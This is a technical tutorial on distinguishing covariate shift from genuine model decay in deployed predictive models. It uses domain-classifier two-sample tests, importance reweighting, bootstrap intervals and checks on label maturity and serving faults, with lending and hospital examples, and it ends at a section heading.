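# How to tell covariate shift from genuine model decay with domain classifiers and importance weighting

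## What a drop in performance can mean

Covariate shift and genuine decay can each cause a deployed predictive model to make more errors than it did when it was approved. Under covariate shift, the mix of cases changes to include more of the kind the model always handled badly, while under genuine decay the model does worse than before on the same kinds of cases. The overall score does not distinguish the two, so analysts use a domain classifier, a second model that learns to tell recent inputs from older ones, and importance weighting, which recomputes the old performance as though the old cases had arrived in the new proportions.

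The comparison needs two datasets. The reference data are labelled cases from the period when the owner accepted the model's performance. A label is the recorded outcome, such as whether a borrower defaulted. The reference data must exclude the cases used to train the model, because a model usually makes fewer errors on those, and the comparison would show a drop even if nothing had changed. The current data are cases from the later period, when performance is lower.

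### Why a fixed model can score worse

A trained model is a formula with fixed numbers in it, so the same input produces the same prediction next year as today. Google Cloud's *Guidelines for developing high quality ML solutions* warn that a model's performance "degrades over time" even without bugs. This common wording is misleading because it suggests that the model itself wears out. What people call decay is a change in the world, in the data pipeline (the software that collects and prepares the inputs), or in the served model (the model as it actually runs, which can differ from the one its developers approved).

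Faults in the served model are easy to overlook because the model's name stays the same. In August and September 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, received worse answers than before. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) attributes this to bugs, one of which affected a small percentage of requests to a single model for a month, and denies that the company deliberately lowered quality to cope with demand. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) counts three separate bugs. Willison (2026) describes a later problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that the models did not cause. One change to the surrounding software was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every turn, which made the tool seem forgetful.

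*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) isolates the effect of the data pipeline on one fixed model at the University of Michigan, which predicts infection with the gut bacterium *Clostridioides difficile*. The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen infected patient gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen uninfected one. The AUC was 0.778 on 2019–20 records from a research database and 0.767 on live data from 2020–21. When the researchers extracted the same 2020–21 hospital stays through the research database, the AUC was 0.783. So the model ranked the later patients no worse than the earlier ones, and the shortfall appeared only when their data came through the live pipeline.

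The drop in that study is small, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so it could be due to chance. The choice of measure also matters. On the Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome), most of the worsening came with the change of year and little with the change of pipeline.

Almeida notes on the engineering blog of the bank Nubank that an undetected mismatch between training data and production data may also lead a bank to lend to high-risk customers it should have refused.

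### Covariate shift, concept shift and genuine decay

X denotes the inputs of a case and Y its outcome. P(X) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and P(Y | X) is the distribution of outcomes among cases with a given input. Their product is the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, and either factor can change between the reference period (ref) and the current one (cur).

In covariate shift only the inputs move:

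P_cur(X) ≠ P_ref(X), while P_cur(Y | X) = P_ref(Y | X).

*Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for the data-testing library DataEval, gives the example of a vehicle detector trained mostly on clear daytime images that then has to work in heavy fog. The detector now receives many images of a kind that was rare in training, but the correct label for any given image has not changed.

In concept shift, also known as concept drift, outcome shift or Y|X shift, the relationship itself moves:

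P_cur(Y | X) ≠ P_ref(Y | X).

The relationship between inputs and labels can change even when the people or things being labelled do not. *dashi* (2026), a paper on a software library for describing dataset shifts, mentions hospitals that switch their definition of sepsis from the SIRS clinical criteria to the SOFA criteria. A patient with identical measurements may then count as a case under only one of the definitions.

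Genuine decay is broader than concept shift. It covers any loss of performance that remains on like-for-like cases, including losses caused by a fault in the model or its pipeline. A pipeline fault can combine features of covariate shift and concept shift. For example, if a lender's system starts recording monthly income in a field that used to hold annual income, this changes both the distribution of recorded income and the default rate at a given recorded income.

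In label shift, the class proportions change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. For example, defaulters may become more common but still resemble those of earlier years. This generally changes both P(X) and P(Y | X), so part of it will appear as concept shift in an analysis that separates changes in P(X) from changes in P(Y | X).

Real examples described as one kind of shift often involve both. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift in lending, and a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as an example of concept shift. But if prices rise along with wages, a borrower on a given income is poorer than before and may be more likely to default, which would make the wage example concept shift as well.

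Published definitions of these terms conflict. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) collects definitions of covariate shift, including one that requires P(Y | X) to change, the reverse of the usual meaning. For problems in which the inputs determine the outcome, the paper's own definition of concept shift requires P(X) to stay the same. It sets aside simultaneous changes in P(X) and P(Y | X) as rare and, at the time, too hard to solve. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) instead assumes that real shifts combine the two. This is the safer assumption for a model in service, since a recession, for example, changes both who applies for loans and who repays them. The looser definition of concept shift allows for this because it lets P(X) change too.

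Even the looser definition doesn't cover inputs that never occurred in the reference period. If a lender starts accepting applicants from a trade it never served before, there is no reference value of P(Y | X) for them, so a change in it is undefined. Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that where inputs from one period never occur in the other, the usual measure of concept shift can take any value. They propose a substitute that pairs each reference input with current inputs close to it and compares their outcomes. This measure always yields a number, but the number depends on how one measures closeness, and it compares similar cases rather than identical ones. Cai and colleagues instead restrict the comparison to inputs that are reasonably common in both periods.

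### Average error depends on the mix

The quantity that links these definitions to a model's score is the conditional error, the expected error at a given input. For a model f and an input x,

e(x) = E( loss(f(X), Y) | X = x ).

If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the conditional error e(x) is the share of wrong predictions among cases with input x. Cai and colleagues call it the conditional risk. It depends on the model and on P(Y | X), but not on how common x is, so it stays the same at every input under pure covariate shift if the model and pipeline are intact. If it rises at some input, either the outcomes for that input have changed or the model or pipeline has. But concept shift doesn't always raise the conditional error, and can even lower it. For example, if applicants whom the model already rates as safe become even safer, the model will make fewer mistakes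 about them.

The average error weights each conditional error by the frequency of its input:

average error = sum over x of P(x) × e(x).

For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. Either factor can raise the total, and we cannot tell from the total alone which one did. The formula holds for any measure that averages a loss over individual cases, such as the error rate or the Brier score. AUC also depends on the mix of cases, but it cannot be written as this sum because it compares pairs of cases.

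A hypothetical lender uses a model to predict whether applicants will default. In the reference period, the model misclassifies 10% of salaried applicants, who make up 80% of the total, and 30% of self-employed applicants, who make up the other 20%. Its average error is therefore 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. Employment type represents all of X here, so we assume that the mix of applicants within each group stays the same. The table shows three possible later periods.

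| | Salaried / self-employed | Error, salaried | Error, self-employed | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 80 / 20 | 10% | 30% | 14% |
| Case A | 50 / 50 | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Case B | 80 / 20 | 16% | 36% | 20% |
| Case C | 50 / 50 | 10% | 38% | 24% |

Case A is covariate shift. The model's error rate within each group is unchanged, but more applicants are now self-employed, and the model is less accurate for that group. Case B is genuine decay. The mix of applicants is unchanged, but the error rate within each group has risen by six points. A monitoring dashboard would show the same rise in overall error, from 14% to 20%, in both cases. In case A, the lender might develop a better model for self-employed applicants or accept that a portfolio with more of them has a higher error rate. Neither would help much in case B, where the lender has to find out what changed and then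 fix a pipeline or retrain the model on recent outcomes.

Case C combines a new mix with decay, and the decay affects only the self-employed. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes such uneven decay as normal. It gives the example of a hypothetical model whose accuracy is 85% in one hospital and 83% in another. A two-point difference may not matter clinically, but the change within some group of patients could still be large enough to cause harm.

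Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, simulated loan portfolios that closely resemble cases A and B. Wang measured performance with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of good and bad borrowers, where a higher value means better separation. In one simulation, the shares of two segments flipped from 70:30 to 30:70, while the model separated good from bad borrowers within each segment as well as before. KS fell from 59.8% to 45.8%, but once Wang adjusted the reference sample to the new proportions, the remaining difference was only −1.5%. In another simulation, the proportions stayed at 50:50 and separation within both segments collapsed, leaving a gap of 47.2% after the same adjustment. Because Wang designed the portfolios to keep the causes separate and knew every borrower's segment,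 the results confirm the arithmetic but are weaker evidence about real portfolios, where the relevant segments may be unknown.

A shift can also raise the score. If the invented lender's mix had moved to 90/10, its error would have fallen to 12% without any improvement in the model. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports eight prediction tasks in which at least half of the input features had shifted between training and test data. In six of them, accuracy was higher on the test data than at validation, in one case by 63.4 percentage points. This can happen when the new data contain more of the majority classes. A favourable mix can also hide genuine decay, so a steady score doesn't prove that the conditional errors are unchanged.

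### The data and the order of the steps

Four kinds of data enter the diagnosis: reference inputs, reference labels, current inputs and current labels. Not every step needs all of them.

| Step | Question | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the drop | Is the difference larger than chance would produce? | Predictions and labels from both periods |
| Test the inputs | Did P(X) change, and by how much? | Inputs from both periods, no labels |
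| Recompute the old performance | What would the model have scored in the reference period on the new mix? | Inputs from both periods, reference predictions and labels |
| Examine the residual | How far is current performance from that recomputed figure? | All of the above, with current labels |

Wang follows much the same order, but checks known business segments separately before the general test of the inputs. An analyst who looks for a cause first may end up explaining a random fluctuation. The residual also means little until the analyst removes the effect of the change in mix, because otherwise the whole six-point rise in case A would look like decay.

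Current labels are usually scarce. A lender may wait a year or more to learn whether a new borrower defaults, but it has the application data on the first day. During that wait, the lender can still test the inputs and recompute the old performance, but the recomputed figure is a forecast that is correct only if the conditional errors have not changed. Checks on inputs alone would miss case B because its mix is the same as in the reference period, so a domain classifier would find no difference.

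The owner should also keep the reference inputs exactly as the model received them, along with the predictions it made. Running those inputs through the served model again is a simple test that needs no labels. If a supposedly frozen model returns different predictions, the served model has changed. The labels must also mean the same thing in both periods. If a lender used to record a default after 90 days without payment and now records one after 60, its model's error rate will change even if every borrower behaves as before.

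## Confirming the drop before looking for its cause

A model's score moves a little from month to month even when nothing has changed, because each month's cases are only a sample. It can also fall because the outcomes come from a different process, the software has a fault, or the business has opened or closed a product line. These explanations are easier to check than a general change in the inputs, and an analyst who skips them may mistake any of them for decay.

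### Chance and materiality

The invented lender's error rate rose from 14% to 20%. If each figure came from 200 loans, a 95% confidence interval for the six-point difference would be about −1 to 13 points, so chance alone could explain the rise. With 2,000 loans in each period, the interval would be about 4 to 8 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

A short formula gives these intervals for an error rate. For more complicated measures, analysts often use the bootstrap, which estimates the noise by resampling the data many times. Wang applies it to the KS statistic:

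KS = max over s of | F_bad(s) − F_good(s) |

Here F_bad(s) is the share of defaulters who scored s or lower, and F_good(s) is the same share among borrowers who repaid. If 70% of defaulters but only 20% of repayers fall at or below some score, and no other score gives a wider gap, the KS is 50%.

Wang tracks the relative change, (KS_cur − KS_ref) / KS_ref. The procedure draws a random sample with replacement from each of four groups (reference defaulters, reference repayers, current defaulters and current repayers), with each sample the same size as its group. These samples give a new pair of KS values and so a new relative change. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the relative changes form the interval.

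This bootstrap is stratified, meaning it samples defaulters and repayers separately, so the number of defaulters stays fixed. That suits KS, which compares the two groups' scores regardless of their relative sizes. An error rate also depends on the proportion of defaulters, so to bootstrap it the lender should resample all of a period's loans together. If some borrowers hold several loans, the lender should resample borrowers rather than loans, because one borrower's loans tend to default together.

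Many lenders also treat a fall in performance beyond a set threshold as a breach and investigate it. Wang's simulations set the threshold at a relative fall of 20%, and the decision depends on where the interval lies.

| 95% interval for the relative change in KS | Classification | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Includes 0 and lies above −20% | No statistically supported deterioration | No further analysis |
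| Lies between −20% and 0 | Significant deterioration, no breach | No further analysis |
| Includes −20% and lies below 0 | Significant deterioration, breach not confirmed | Monitor more often |
| Lies below −20% | Confirmed material breach | Look for the cause |

A statistically significant drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be small. On a portfolio of half a million loans, the interval might run from −4% to −2%. The fall would then almost certainly be real, but far too small to breach the 20% threshold. In one of Wang's simulations, by contrast, KS fell by 20.5%, which a dashboard would show as a breach. But the interval included values on both sides of −20%, so the true fall could have been smaller than the threshold.

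The table has no row for an interval that includes both 0 and −20%, such as −35% to 5%. Small samples often give intervals this wide. Applying Wang's general rule, that an interval containing zero provides insufficient evidence of a change, would end the inquiry without ruling out a serious breach. The lender should therefore collect more outcomes before deciding.

A relative threshold also depends on the measure. The lender's error rate rose from 14% to 20%, a relative increase of 43%, while its accuracy fell from 86% to 80%, a relative decrease of 7%. A 20% threshold would flag the change in error rate but not the change in accuracy, although both describe the same predictions.

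Some measures can improve while the lender's results get worse. In an example from Hand (2004), *Good practice in retail credit scorecard assessment*, a lender accepts every applicant above a fixed score. After a change in how defaulters score, the Gini coefficient (2 × AUC − 1) among accepted applicants rises from 0.32 to 0.63, but the share of defaulters among them (the bad rate) also rises, from 4.72% to 5.25%. Hand makes the same criticism of KS. The bad rate is therefore worth bootstrapping too, since it is closer to what the lender loses money on.

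Repeating the check every month makes a false alarm more likely. If nothing has changed, a 95% interval will still lie wholly below zero about 2.5% of the time, and over twelve independent checks the chance of at least one such result is about 26%. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) points to confidence sequences as a remedy, because these intervals remain valid however often the analyst checks, but the paper's experiments use fixed thresholds.

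### Outcomes that have not matured

A bootstrap interval measures only sampling noise. If the labels in the two periods are not comparable, more data will narrow the interval but won't make them comparable.

Hand notes that a lender knows a borrower is bad as soon as they default, but can't be certain a borrower is good until the loan ends. Suppose the reference loans are two years old and the current ones are four months old. Because the current labels are immature, a current borrower who will default in month ten still counts as a repayer. If the model predicted default for this borrower, its correct prediction counts as an error, which can create an apparent drop in performance. If it predicted repayment, its error counts as correct, which can hide a real drop.

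The current period is usually missing more outcomes than the earlier one. *Deriving the term-structure of loan write-off risk under IFRS 9* (2026) describes loan data as a triangle, in which newer loans have more of their outcomes cut off by the end of the observation period.

The usual remedy is to give both periods the same outcome window. The lender could define the label as default within twelve months and use only loans at least twelve months old in each dataset. According to Solozobov, payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before evaluating a fraud model.

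Waiting for labels can let a drop go unnoticed, as *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) illustrates. Its simulation ran for 20 steps, with an alarm for any fall of more than 5% in precision, the share of flagged cases that turn out to be genuine. When labels were delayed by one month, or 18 steps, the alarm never went off before the simulation ended. Watching the inputs during the wait helps only partly. Solozobov tested indirect indicators on about 590,000 card transactions with artificial shifts. The indicators detected every shift that changed the inputs, but missed concept shift when the inputs stayed the same.

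A lender that can't wait for open loans to close can work out how much the missing outcomes could matter. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026), an experiment on repayment schedules, counted loans still open at the end as repaid, although many were dormant and would probably default. Its main finding held when the researchers made opposite extreme assumptions about the open loans in the two groups they compared. For an error rate, the most favourable assumption is that every open loan will turn out as the model predicted. If the current error rate is still well above 14% under that assumption, immature labels can't explain the rise.

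Early repayment also needs the same treatment in both periods. On one set of consumer loans, *The C-index illusion* (2026) reports a twelve-month default rate of either 22.2% or 20.0%, depending on the statistical method. The higher figure treats people who repaid early as if they were no longer observed but could still default, while the lower one accounts for the fact that they can't. The gap was widest among the riskiest borrowers, so a lender that changed methods between the two periods would see its measured default rate change most for that group.

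Some organisations use substitute labels when the real ones are slow to arrive. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports, so that hospitals can compare them with an imaging model's predictions. The extraction makes mistakes too, and if the extraction changes between periods, the imaging model's measured performance may also change.

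### Outcomes seen only for approved cases

A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so the invented lender's 14% can describe only people who received a loan. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives loan approval as an example of a system where only accepted or flagged cases ever receive labels. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples in diagnostic testing, child welfare, hiring and financial auditing.

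*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) has unusually good data on the size of the problem. Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have refused. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the 39,579 approved in the usual way.

The researchers then tried to predict how well a scoring model would perform on the random sample. Estimates based only on ordinary approved loans had a root mean square error of about 0.12 in AUC. Reweighting the approved loans to resemble all applicants did no better, with an error of about 0.13. The researchers note that a reweighted sample still contains nobody from the groups that the lender always refused. A third method added the refused applicants, drew random outcomes for them from default probabilities based on earlier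 scores, and averaged the AUC over many draws. This cut the error to about 0.01, but that result depends on having reasonable probabilities for people whose outcomes nobody observed.

The lender can still check whether the model has become worse on the kind of applicant it approves, as long as the approval rule stays the same. A change in the rule can make even that comparison misleading. *A statistical technique to enhance application scorecard monitoring* (Kritzinger and van Vuuren, 2019) examines a scoring model whose Gini coefficient among accepted applicants was 36% at development and 48% after launch. Launching a new scorecard changes who gets accepted, so the two figures describe different groups of people. On a comparable basis, the development figure was 45%, so most of the apparent improvement came from the change in who was accepted. A change in the other direction could look like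 decay.

The lender should therefore keep a record of its approval rules and compare only applicants whom both the old and the new rules would have accepted. This works less well if staff override the score for reasons missing from the data, such as a court judgment. If loan officers refuse applicants for such reasons more often in one period, two groups with identical recorded inputs may carry different risks. Approving a small random share of applications avoids the problem, but the lender bears the extra defaults.

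### Predictions that change the outcome

A useful prediction often leads someone to prevent the predicted event. In Hand's example, a bank identifies a customer as likely to default and takes remedial action. If the action works, fewer customers default than the model predicted, and the bank can learn little about the model's accuracy from the difference.

Suppose a hospital model correctly predicts that each of 100 patients has a 40% risk of a complication without treatment, and treatment halves that risk. If doctors treat no one, about 40 patients will have the complication. If they treat a quarter of the patients, about 35 will, and if they treat everyone, about 20 will. The model then appears to overstate the risk by a factor of two. Its measured accuracy falls as doctors trust it more and treat more patients, even though its predictions of the risk without treatment are still right.

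In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) examine the obvious solution of looking only at untreated patients. These patients mostly have low predicted risk, and who goes untreated changes as doctors' habits change, so an AUC or error rate calculated on them can trigger a false alarm or delay a real one. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes similar behaviour with a hospital readmission model, where patients at high predicted risk tend to receive more follow-up.

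Feng and colleagues propose comparing untreated patients who have the same predicted risk. For example, the hospital can check whether 40% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40% still have the complication. This comparison is valid if, at a given predicted risk, doctors' decisions are unrelated to how the patient would have fared untreated. It also works if doctors use information missing from the records, as long as the resulting bias stays constant, because the bias then cancels out when the hospital compares the two periods. Neither condition is easy to verify. The method also needs enough untreated patients at each level of risk, so a hospital that treats every high-risk patient can't use it to check the high-risk predictions, which matter most.

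### Model version, preprocessing and serving

Both scores must also come from the same system. A matching version number does not guarantee this, as the faults at Anthropic in August and September 2025 showed. InfoQ describes a routing error that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A server misconfiguration corrupted the output of three models for between four and nine days. A hidden compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The faults produced different symptoms on different hardware and at first looked like normal variation.

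A fault that affects a minority of requests can look like the effect of a harder mix of cases. If 16% of the invented lender's applications went to a broken server, and the model misclassified half of them, the overall error rate would rise from 14% to just under 20%. The lender can detect this by comparing error rates across servers, software versions and dates. If it assigns applications to servers at random, the error rate should be about the same on each.

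Changes to the software around a model can do as much damage as faults in serving it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from spring 2026 to three changes in its programming tool and related products. The API was unaffected. One change introduced the bug mentioned earlier, which kept clearing the model's old reasoning. Another lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works before answering. The third added an instruction to keep responses short, which caused a 3% drop in one later evaluation. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

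Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. The reasoning bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions. A test of short, fresh requests would probably have missed it.

Rerunning a predictive model on its stored inputs finds faults in the model and the software that runs it. The lender can also check the preprocessing by running its current version on the stored raw applications and comparing the results with the inputs the model originally received. A language model may answer the same request differently each time, so its developers have to repeat the requests and compare average scores.

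Replaying old records will not reveal a fault in the live data feed, such as a supplier that has started sending incomes in a different unit. To find such a fault, the lender needs to get the same recent cases by two routes and compare them, as the Michigan hospital researchers did.

### Segments that entered, left or grew

Once the labels and the system are comparable, the lender can account for changes in its business that it already knows about, such as a new product, a closed sales channel or more customers of one type. It can adjust for these by segment, meaning by product, sales channel or customer type, without a domain classifier.

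For segments present in both periods, each reference case receives a weight equal to the segment's current share divided by its reference share. In case A, where the mix moved from 80/20 to 50/50, the weights are:

salaried: 50% / 80% = 0.625

self-employed: 50% / 20% = 2.5

In case A, the reweighted reference error is 0.8 × 0.625 × 10% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 30% = 20%. The current error is also 20%, so the change in mix explains the whole rise. In case B both weights are 1, so reweighting leaves the reference error at 14% and explains none of the six-point rise. Case C has the same weights as case A, so its reweighted error is also 20%, but its current error is 24%. The remaining four points come from the self-employed, whose error rate rose by eight points and who now make up half the total.

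KS takes a little more work because it is not an average over cases. Wang applies the weights when calculating the score distributions of good and bad borrowers, then finds the largest gap between the weighted distributions.

Segments that exist in only one period cannot receive a meaningful weight, so Wang separates them from the rest. In the formula below, "shared" means that the calculation includes only segments present in both periods, and KS_rew is the shared reference KS after reweighting:

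KS_cur − KS_ref = (KS_ref,shared − KS_ref) + (KS_rew − KS_ref,shared) + (KS_cur,shared − KS_rew) + (KS_cur − KS_cur,shared)

| Component | Source of the change |
|---|---|
| KS_ref,shared − KS_ref | Segments that have left |
| KS_rew − KS_ref,shared | New proportions among shared segments |
| KS_cur,shared − KS_rew | Gap that remains on the same segment mix |
| KS_cur − KS_cur,shared | Segments that have entered |

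Wang divides the remaining gap by KS_rew to get the aligned gap, and continues the diagnosis only if the aligned gap still breaches the threshold. Of the simulated portfolios described earlier, the diagnosis stops for the one whose mix flipped (an aligned gap of −1.5%) and continues for the one whose separation collapsed (47.2%).

In another simulation, a segment that made up 40% of the reference portfolio disappeared, and a new one, in which the model performed less well, accounted for 30% of the current portfolio. KS fell from 68.9% to 55.0%, but the aligned gap was −1.4%. This rules out model decay only in the segment that was present throughout. The new segment has no earlier performance to compare with, so the lender has to monitor it separately and establish a benchmark.

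A fourth simulation combined all these changes and exposed a weakness in the order of the steps. KS fell by 16.5% overall, with the remaining gap on shared segments accounting for 7.1 points. The model had become worse in both shared segments, but the total drop was below the 20% threshold, so the first check would have ended the diagnosis. A lender with a few large segments should therefore run the bootstrap on each one as well as on the whole portfolio.

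Segment weights correct only for differences captured by the lender's segments. If self-employed borrowers used to be mostly established shopkeepers and are now mostly new freelancers, their share of the portfolio may stay the same while their typical inputs change. Wang next uses a domain classifier to look for such changes within the shared segments.

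## Testing whether the inputs changed

If the lender looked for changes within segments by comparing one input at a time between periods, such as the distribution of income, it would miss changes in how the inputs combine. For example, incomes may have fallen among self-employed applicants and risen among salaried ones while the overall distribution of income stayed the same. A domain classifier uses all the inputs together. Statisticians call the resulting test a classifier two-sample test, and *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes it as widely used for data with many inputs.

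### The procedure

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, trace the idea to a 2003 paper by Friedman and set it out in five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of reference and current cases, leave out their outcomes, and label each reference case 0 and each current case 1.
2. Pool the cases, shuffle them, and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the label from the inputs.
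4. Calculate its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare that accuracy with 50%, which is what guessing would achieve.

If the inputs have the same distribution in both periods, they contain no information about which period they came from, and a classifier can beat guessing only by luck. An accuracy clearly above 50% therefore means the distributions differ.

In case A, the mix moved from 80% salaried and 20% self-employed to 50/50. The best available rule labels every self-employed applicant "current" and every salaried one "reference". It is right for 80% of the reference cases and 50% of the current ones, so its accuracy is 65%. In case B, the mix did not change, and the same rule is right 50% of the time.

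A positive result does not show how the change affects the deployed model. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) add that the result may come from a change in the population or from a fault in the data pipeline.

### How far above 50% is enough

If the inputs have not changed, the domain classifier has a 1/2 chance of being right on each test case, and the number of correct predictions follows a binomial distribution. With n test cases, the accuracy is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). For 1,000 test cases, the standard deviation is √(1/4,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.0158 = 0.526 is significant at the 5% level.

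The power of the test is the probability that it detects a change that really exists. Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive this approximation:

power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) )

Here ε is the classifier's true accuracy minus 1/2, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 1.645 for a 5% test.

| True accuracy | Test cases | Accuracy needed | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (case A) | 100 | 0.582 | 92% |
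| 0.53 | 1,000 | 0.526 | 60% |
| 0.53 | 4,000 | 0.513 | 98% |
| 0.51 | 1,000 | 0.526 | 16% |
| 0.51 | 4,000 | 0.513 | 35% |

A change as large as the one in case A is easy to detect, but a subtle one takes thousands of test cases to detect, so a negative result from a small test set is weak evidence that the inputs stayed the same. With 100,000 test cases, even an accuracy of 0.503 is significantly better than chance, though the difference may be too small to matter.

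The 50% benchmark holds only for samples of equal size. If 90% of the pooled cases come from the reference period, a classifier that always predicts "reference" is 90% accurate without learning anything. The lender can draw equal numbers from each period or use a measure that does not depend on the proportions.

### Statistics that use more information than accuracy

Accuracy records only whether the predicted probability falls on the right side of one half. A case that the classifier assigns to the current period with probability 0.99 counts the same as one with probability 0.51. The domain AUC uses the order of the probabilities instead. It is the chance that a randomly chosen current case receives a higher probability of being current than a randomly chosen reference case does. If nothing has changed it is 0.5 on average, whatever the sample sizes, and its standard deviation is

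√( (n_ref + n_cur + 1) / (12 × n_ref × n_cur) ),

where n_ref and n_cur are the numbers of test cases from each period. With 500 of each, this is about 0.018, so a domain AUC above 0.530 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose one input has a bell-shaped distribution in both periods and its average has risen by 0.15 standard deviations. The best possible domain classifier then has an accuracy of 0.53 and a domain AUC of 0.542. With 500 test cases from each period, the accuracy test would detect the change about 60% of the time and the AUC test about 75%.

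Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, use the probabilities themselves. If p(x) is the probability that a case with input x is current, Bayes' theorem gives

P_cur(x) / P_ref(x) = [ p(x) / (1 − p(x)) ] × ( n_cases,ref / n_cases,cur ),

where the last factor is the number of reference cases divided by the number of current cases in the pooled data. The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is also the importance weight in a later step. Their statistic is the average logarithm of this ratio over the current cases. By a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false-alarm rate has more power than one based on the true ratio. The estimated ratio comes close to this if the classifier's probabilities are accurate everywhere, a condition the researchers themselves call somewhat strong. In one of their simulations, with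 100 inputs and 100 cases per sample, the average of either one input or all 100 had moved. Every accuracy test had less power than the probability test with the same type of classifier.

Using accuracy as the test statistic sacrifices only limited power, at least in simple settings. In *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016) studied two normal distributions that differ only in their averages and found that the accuracy test's power improves with more data at the best possible rate, apart from a constant factor. For weak shifts among many inputs, their formulas imply that the accuracy test needs about 2.5 times as many cases as the best test. This may matter a great deal to a hospital with 300 patients, though it matters little to a bank with a million applications.

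### Permutation tests and cross-fitting

A permutation test replaces the normal approximation with a direct simulation of chance. The analyst shuffles the period labels, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this many times. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed, is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that match or beat the real result) / (1 + number of shuffles).

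If 12 of 999 shuffles give a domain AUC as high as the real one, p is 13/1,000, or 0.013.

With a separate test set, the analyst can keep the trained classifier and shuffle only the test labels, which takes seconds. The method of Cai, Goggin and Jiang has no separate test set, so the analyst has to retrain the classifier after each shuffle. Retraining keeps the comparison fair because each shuffled result then contains as much overfitting as the real one.

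With cross-fitting, the analyst does not have to set aside half the data for testing. They divide the cases into, say, five groups, train a classifier on four, and calculate the domain AUC on the held-out fifth group. They repeat this until each group has been the test set, then average the five AUCs.

But the five classifiers share most of their training cases, so their AUCs are not independent. Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, prove that a normal approximation still works if the training procedure is stable, meaning replacing one training case barely changes the classifier's predictions. They developed the method to check whether a model's predicted probabilities match real outcomes, but the test statistic is the same kind of AUC. An analyst who doubts this stability can use a single split, or a permutation test that repeats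 the whole cross-fitting after each shuffle. With 999 shuffles and five groups, the permutation test requires training 4,995 extra classifiers.

Chen and Lei also test whether the AUC exceeds 0.5 by more than a tolerance chosen in advance, instead of testing whether the two distributions are identical. The two are rarely identical in real data, and without the tolerance, a very large sample could trigger an alarm over a trivial difference.

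### Choosing the classifier

A domain classifier can detect only the patterns it can represent. In the earlier example, incomes rose for salaried applicants and fell for the self-employed, but the overall distribution of each variable stayed the same. A logistic regression that adds up separate effects of income and employment type would miss this change. Decision trees can detect it because they can split first on employment type and then on income.

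Flexible classifiers also need more training data, which leaves fewer cases for the test. Suppose the lender has 2,000 pooled cases. A simple classifier trained on 500 of them reaches a true accuracy of 0.53 and has a 75% chance of detecting the change when tested on the remaining 1,500. A flexible classifier trained on 1,000 cases reaches 0.54 and has an 81% chance of detecting it when tested on the other 1,000. If the flexible classifier reached only 0.535, its chance would fall to 72%, and the simple classifier would be the better choice.

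The best type of classifier depends on how the inputs changed. Cai, Goggin and Jiang simulated two shifts of the same total size. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, matched the theoretical limit on power when one of 100 inputs moved a lot. A support vector machine, which separates the groups with a single smooth boundary, came close to that limit when all 100 moved slightly. Lopez-Paz and Oquab saw no significant gain from making their classifiers more flexible, and their neural network had only one hidden layer of 20 units.

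Random forests and boosted trees are reasonable defaults for a table of loan applications. The analyst may compare several types of classifier, but only within the training set. Trying ten classifiers on the test set and reporting the best one makes it more likely that a significant result is due to chance.

### Errors that create a false signal

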